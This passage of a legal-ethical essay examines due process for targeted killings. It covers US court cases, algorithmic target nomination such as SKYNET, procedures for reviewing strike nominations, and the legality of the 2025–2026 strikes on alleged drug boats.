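Investigations after a strike can be slow. In July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on the Gaza house of Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's military wing, killing him and at least 13 civilians. In 2011 a government commission concluded that the harm to civilians had been disproportionate in hindsight, blamed gaps in the intelligence, and found no grounds for criminal charges.

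American courts have said more about detention than about killing. An Afghan militia captured Yaser Hamdi, a U.S. citizen, in 2001 and handed him to American forces, who held him without charge as an enemy combatant. The government's evidence was a short statement by a Defense Department official. Hamdi's father said his son had gone to Afghanistan to do relief work.

In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed Hamdi more process than he had received. Justice O'Connor wrote in the main opinion that a citizen detained as an enemy combatant must learn the factual basis for that classification and have a fair chance to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker. The hearing could allow hearsay and put the burden of proof on the prisoner once the government had produced credible evidence. O'Connor required this process only when officials decided to keep holding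 someone, not at the initial capture on the battlefield. Hamdi never had his hearing, because the government sent him to Saudi Arabia that October after he agreed to give up his citizenship.

Justice Thomas, dissenting, pointed to a 2002 drone strike in Yemen that killed an al-Qaeda leader and an American citizen. He argued that if due process required notice and a hearing before the government could detain Hamdi, it would seem to require the same before a missile strike, a result he considered absurd.

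Murphy and Radsan (2009), in *Due Process and Targeted Killing of Terrorists*, reply that *Hamdi* required a hearing after capture, so the equivalent for a strike is a review afterward. They cite *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), in which the Supreme Court let health officials destroy supposedly rotten food without a hearing because its owner could sue for its value later. This answers Thomas's claim of absurdity. But a later hearing could compensate the owner if the food was good, or release Hamdi, while a review after a strike can't do anything comparable for the person killed.

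*Hamdi* also supports more care before a planned strike than Thomas allows. O'Connor distinguished a seizure during fighting from a later decision made with time to think. An officer who considers Anton's file on Monday for a strike on Thursday has that time. Although Anton cannot attend a hearing, she has no excuse for omitting procedures that do not require his presence.

In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American-born cleric in Yemen whom officials accused of planning attacks for al-Qaeda, asked a court to stop the government from killing his son. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, Judge John Bates dismissed the case because the father could not sue on his son's behalf and because the decision whether to kill him belonged to the elected branches. Bates was plainly uneasy and asked why the government needed a judge's approval to wiretap an American abroad but not to kill one.

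A drone strike killed Anwar al-Aulaqi in September 2011, and no court ever examined the evidence against him. Another strike killed his 16-year-old son two weeks later, though the government said it had not specifically targeted the boy. Relatives sued for damages, and in *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* (2014) Judge Rosemary Collyer held that courts could hear such a claim and that the family had adequately alleged a violation of Anwar's right to due process. She dismissed the suit anyway, because Congress had not authorized damages and she thought judges should not create that remedy for wartime decisions.

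Collyer later heard *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), brought by Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. Leaked American slides showed that SKYNET, a program that looked for patterns in phone and travel records, had flagged him as a likely member of al-Qaeda. He had an innocent explanation much like Anton's, since his work involved traveling to meet members of al-Qaeda. Collyer dismissed his claim because being flagged by the program did not show that anyone had decided to kill him.

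She let an American journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, continue his lawsuit. He said he had narrowly escaped five airstrikes in Syria and wanted a chance to contest his place on any target list. The government then invoked its privilege to keep state secrets out of court, and she dismissed his case too. In 2021 an appeals court ruled that he had not plausibly shown that the United States was behind the strikes. A person who suspects that software has nominated him as a target will usually have the same difficulty showing it, because the government holds the evidence.

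### Due process without a court

In a March 2012 speech, between the two Al-Aulaqi rulings, Attorney General Eric Holder defended the killing of citizens. "The Constitution guarantees due process, it does not guarantee judicial process," he said, as the ABA Journal reported. He thought the government could kill a citizen who was a senior al-Qaeda leader planning to kill Americans if it had determined after careful review that he posed an imminent threat, if capture was not feasible, and if the operation complied with the law of war.

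Holder was right that due process does not always involve a judge, since officials hold hearings on benefits, licenses and much else. But those hearings usually give the person notice and a chance to be heard, and Holder's review did not. Lawfare's *The White Paper and Due Process* criticizes a Justice Department memo on the same policy for treating due process as a weighing of interests, detached from the two principles that normally organize it. The officials who conducted Holder's review also belonged to the government that wanted to kill the man.

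The policy also seemed to give a citizen less protection from death than from prison. *Hamdi* entitled a captured citizen to contest the evidence against him, but a citizen killed by a missile before capture got only the officials' private review. The ACLU's *In Targeted Killing Speech, Holder Mischaracterizes Debate Over Judicial Review* objected that no judge would examine the evidence before or after the killing. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2012) described the program as imposing capital punishment without judicial review.

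Calling the strikes capital punishment assumes the point in dispute, since Holder justified them as defense against an imminent attack. The comparison with detention is a stronger objection because it needs no such assumption. Detention and killing both stop an enemy from fighting, and both depend on finding that the person is an enemy. An army could reply that it can safely give a hearing to a prisoner but not to a man at large. That explains the lack of a hearing before a strike, but it does not justify making the finding with less care. Requiring a hearing only for detention also gives officials a reason to prefer killing, because they can then avoid proving their case.

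### Weighing another half hour

Courts usually use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process is due. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court weighed what the person stands to lose, how much a further safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistaken loss, and how much that safeguard would burden the government. It ruled against Eldridge because he could have a full hearing later and recover any money owed to him, and because the decision depended mostly on written medical reports.

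Murphy and Radsan apply this test to drone strikes. They consider the target's life and everyone's interest in preventing a government from acquiring a secret power to kill that nobody can check. They weigh these interests against the danger that judges will meddle in decisions they don't understand or expose intelligence sources. They conclude that courts should hear the rare lawsuit that survives the government's many defenses, and that the CIA's inspector general or a similar official should investigate every targeted killing.

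The Supreme Court has since weakened the legal basis for both conclusions. In *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020) it refused to let the parents of a Mexican teenager sue the American border agent who had shot him across the border. In another case that year it said foreigners outside American territory have no constitutional rights, whereas Murphy and Radsan think due process binds the government everywhere. The test remains useful for helping an army decide whether a safeguard is worth having, regardless of who the targets are.

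Suppose software in the first city nominates 100 men, of whom 15 are not fighters. A reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each file would catch eight of those 15. Reviewing all 100 files would take 50 hours of officers' time, or a little over six hours for each innocent man saved, and few people would think that too long.

The value of the same half hour of review depends on the list and on the checks already done. In the table below, the second review catches two of the seven mistakes that the first one missed. The last row assumes that reviewers in the second city catch mistakes at the same rate as in the first. No review rejects a real fighter.

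| | Mistakes caught | Officers' time | Time per mistake caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 15 of 100 nominations wrong | 8 | 50 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Second review of the 92 that remain | 2 | 46 hours | 23 hours |
| First review, 52 of 100 nominations wrong | 28 | 50 hours | 1.8 hours |

An army therefore cannot decide how carefully to review nominations until it knows roughly how often they are wrong. American experience with detention suggests that the risk of error can be high. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court allowed foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay to challenge their detention in federal court, and judges then ruled for the prisoner in more than half of the first fifty or so cases they decided. The military had held those men as enemies for years on evidence that a judge found insufficient. The rulings don't show that most of them were innocent, since the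 evidence was old and some of it was unusable.

The best argument against the review is that people may die because of the delay. If ten officers divide the 100 files, they finish in five hours, and some of the 85 real fighters may attack someone in that time. The review saves eight men, and probably some of their families, but it would increase the total number of deaths if the delay let fighters kill more people than that. Reviewers will also reject some strikes on real fighters, who will then remain free to fight.

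The risk of such losses depends on what the fighters are doing. A man filmed beside a loaded rocket launcher may kill people within minutes, so the army should not delay a strike for a half-hour review. If the army plans to strike a man asleep at home later in the week, a 30-minute review of his file is unlikely to give him time to kill anyone. Murphy and Radsan's later article, *Notice and an Opportunity to Be Heard Before the President Kills You*, similarly distinguishes strikes on named people, which allow time for deliberation, from tank battles. An army could exempt urgent cases from the review, provided it checked afterwards that they had been urgent.

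The *Mathews* test has a more basic limitation when a life is at stake. *Due Process in Targeted Killing* (Pearlstein 2013) points out that much of the case law concerns property, which the government can pay for, and that the cases on liberty rest at least implicitly on the chance to correct a mistake. The test also addresses only whether another safeguard is worth the burden it imposes. After the first review, seven of the remaining 92 men, nearly 8 percent, are not fighters. A further review might be too burdensome, but that would not make it lawful to strike all 92. Each man is still presumed to be a civilian, and the officer has to decide whether the evidence about him overcomes that presumption.

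### Which capital safeguards an army can use

A capital defendant receives notice of the case against him and answers it at a hearing. Armies normally cannot give a target notice or a hearing. A fighter who learned of his nomination would hide, and if his group saw a list of flagged phone numbers, they would know which phones to throw away. Murphy and Radsan suggest that the United States could still publish some targets' names where this would not compromise security. That is plausible for a notorious leader, who may already know that he is wanted and could surrender, but not for thousands of men whom software has found in phone records.

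Other safeguards do not require the target to be present. Federal appeal judges must explain a decision on a death sentence in writing, and an officer can do the same for a strike. She would write down which facts make Anton a fighter, which legal test she used, what evidence suggested otherwise and why she rejected it. "Score of 93" would not count as a reason. Brehm thinks people must stay involved enough in algorithmic targeting to explain the reasoning behind a decision in the particular case. An officer who never saw the underlying evidence could not give that explanation.

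Writing reasons takes little time. At five minutes per file, 100 files would take just over eight hours. Officers under pressure may copy the same sentence into every file, but a supervisor can easily find copied sentences. If officers only have to click a button, she cannot see whether they thought about the file first.

The army could also assign an officer to oppose each strike. She would see the whole file and look for evidence that Anton is a civilian, such as the two cousins who explain his calls. If the army followed a rule like the one in *Hall*, under which a score alone cannot settle the matter, she would be responsible for finding the other evidence. The American court that approves secret surveillance offers a precedent. Its judges usually hear only from the government, but since 2015 they have been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side in important cases.

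An assigned opponent cannot do everything a defense lawyer does. She works for the army that wants to attack Anton, and he cannot tell her that his brother has been using the phone. The military tribunals that reviewed detentions at Guantánamo show how badly an internal check can work. Stephen Abraham, an officer who had served on one, told the Supreme Court in 2007 that the collection of evidence was haphazard and that commanders pressed members to find that prisoners were enemy combatants. An opponent therefore needs a superior who has no stake in the number of strikes. She also needs the power to delay a strike that isn't urgent, or officers can ignore her. Even if she has both, the approver must still meet the four conditions for considering a target, because her objections are useless if nobody has time to read them.

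An investigation after the strike partly replaces the appeal. It can identify mistakes, lead to punishment or compensation, and correct the army's estimate of how reliable its software is. *McKerr v. United Kingdom* concerned three men whom police in Northern Ireland shot dead in 1982. The European Court of Human Rights held that the state must begin an investigation promptly, without waiting for the family to complain. The investigators must be independent of the people involved, and the inquiry must be capable of leading to punishment and open to some public scrutiny.

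Murphy and Radsan accept less publicity where it would harm national security. But too much secrecy can prevent an investigation. Kebriaei's *The Distance Between Principle and Practice* describes an American cruise missile strike in Yemen in December 2009 that killed 41 members of two families, about half of them children. The United States at first refused to comment, while Yemeni officials claimed that their own aircraft had carried out the attack. A Yemeni parliamentary committee later found errors in the coordinates.

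Investigating only complaints would also give an army a false idea of its error rate, because many families in enemy territory cannot complain or do not know whom to ask. The army would learn more by thoroughly investigating a random sample of strikes. Investigators could use the written reasons to learn what the officer believed, and the opponent's notes to learn whether anyone had warned her.

### Strikes without an agreed war

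All of these procedures help an officer decide who is a fighter, and they assume that a war exists. But since September 2025 the United States has been killing people in a campaign whose status as a war is disputed.

The American military has been attacking boats that it accuses of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. On November 30, 2026, a strike in the Caribbean killed six people and brought the death toll to at least 246, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Southern Command Destroys 70th Suspected Drug Boat* counted an earlier strike as the 70th that the military had made public. After the November strike, the military cited "confirmed intelligence" that the boat was trafficking drugs but gave no evidence. ABP Live's *6 Killed As US Strikes 'Narco-Trafficking' Boat In Caribbean*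 (2026) notes that the military's statement did not identify anyone on board. The strikes test the law more than the technology, since none of these reports mentions software choosing the boats.

President Trump says the United States is in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels. In a 2025 notice to Congress, his administration called the people on the boats "unlawful combatants," the label that Israel's court had rejected. International tribunals generally find a war between a state and an armed group only if the group is organized and the fighting is prolonged and fairly intense. Critics answer that the cartels sell drugs and are not fighting American forces, and that an overdose is not an armed attack. The critics have much the better argument on this point, because the drug trade kills many Americans but so do other illegal trades that are not considered wars.

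If no war exists, human rights law governs the strikes, and it lets officials kill only when necessary to protect someone from a threat to life. A boat carrying cocaine hundreds of miles from shore poses no such threat to anyone nearby. The Coast Guard has long stopped such boats by disabling their engines and arresting the crews. An arrested courier would normally face prison in the United States, where federal law allows a death sentence only for leaders of very large drug enterprises and never makes it automatic. General Comment 36 goes further and rules out the death penalty for any drug offense.

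Even if a war existed, the military would still have to establish that the people on each boat belonged to the enemy. Representative Sara Jacobs said after a Pentagon briefing in October 2025 that officials did not think they needed to identify the individuals before a strike. A link between the boat and a cartel would not be enough under the ICRC's test, since a hired boatman has no combat function. It might not be enough under the American test either, if the boatman was paid for one trip. According to Coast Guard figures cited by Senator Rand Paul, roughly a fifth of the boats the Coast Guard stopped on suspicion of smuggling carried no drugs. The intelligence behind the strikes may be better than that, and crews sometimes throw drugs overboard. But officials can investigate after an arrest, whereas a strike usually destroys the evidence.

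The treatment of survivors shows how much depends on the chosen body of law. In the first attack, in September 2025, two people survived and were trying to climb back onto the boat when the military struck it again, a source told CBS News. The law of war protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, and the Defense Department's manual cites an order to fire on them as an example of a clearly illegal order. The department and some Republicans in Congress argue that the two may still have been in the fight. After a strike in October, the Navy rescued two men and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. Ecuador released its citizen, saying it had no evidence that he had committed a crime there.

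Better files on the targets would not resolve the main dispute, which is whether there is a war at all. An officer could identify every man on a boat, record her reasons and consider the strongest objections, and the killings would still be unlawful if there was no war. Brehm argues that the people who control a weapon must determine which body of law governs its use before they use it. Officers running a campaign are badly placed to answer that question impartially, because a finding that there is no war would end the campaign. Congress could answer it by voting on whether to authorize the fighting, and a court might have to. Ecuadorian fishermen who survived a strike are suing the administration, as are the families of two men from Trinidad killed in another. The Trinidadian families rely partly on the Death on the High Seas Act, a 1920 law on wrongful deaths at sea. The Al-Aulaqi family's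 suit failed because no statute authorized their claim, and the Act may spare the Trinidadian families that obstacle.
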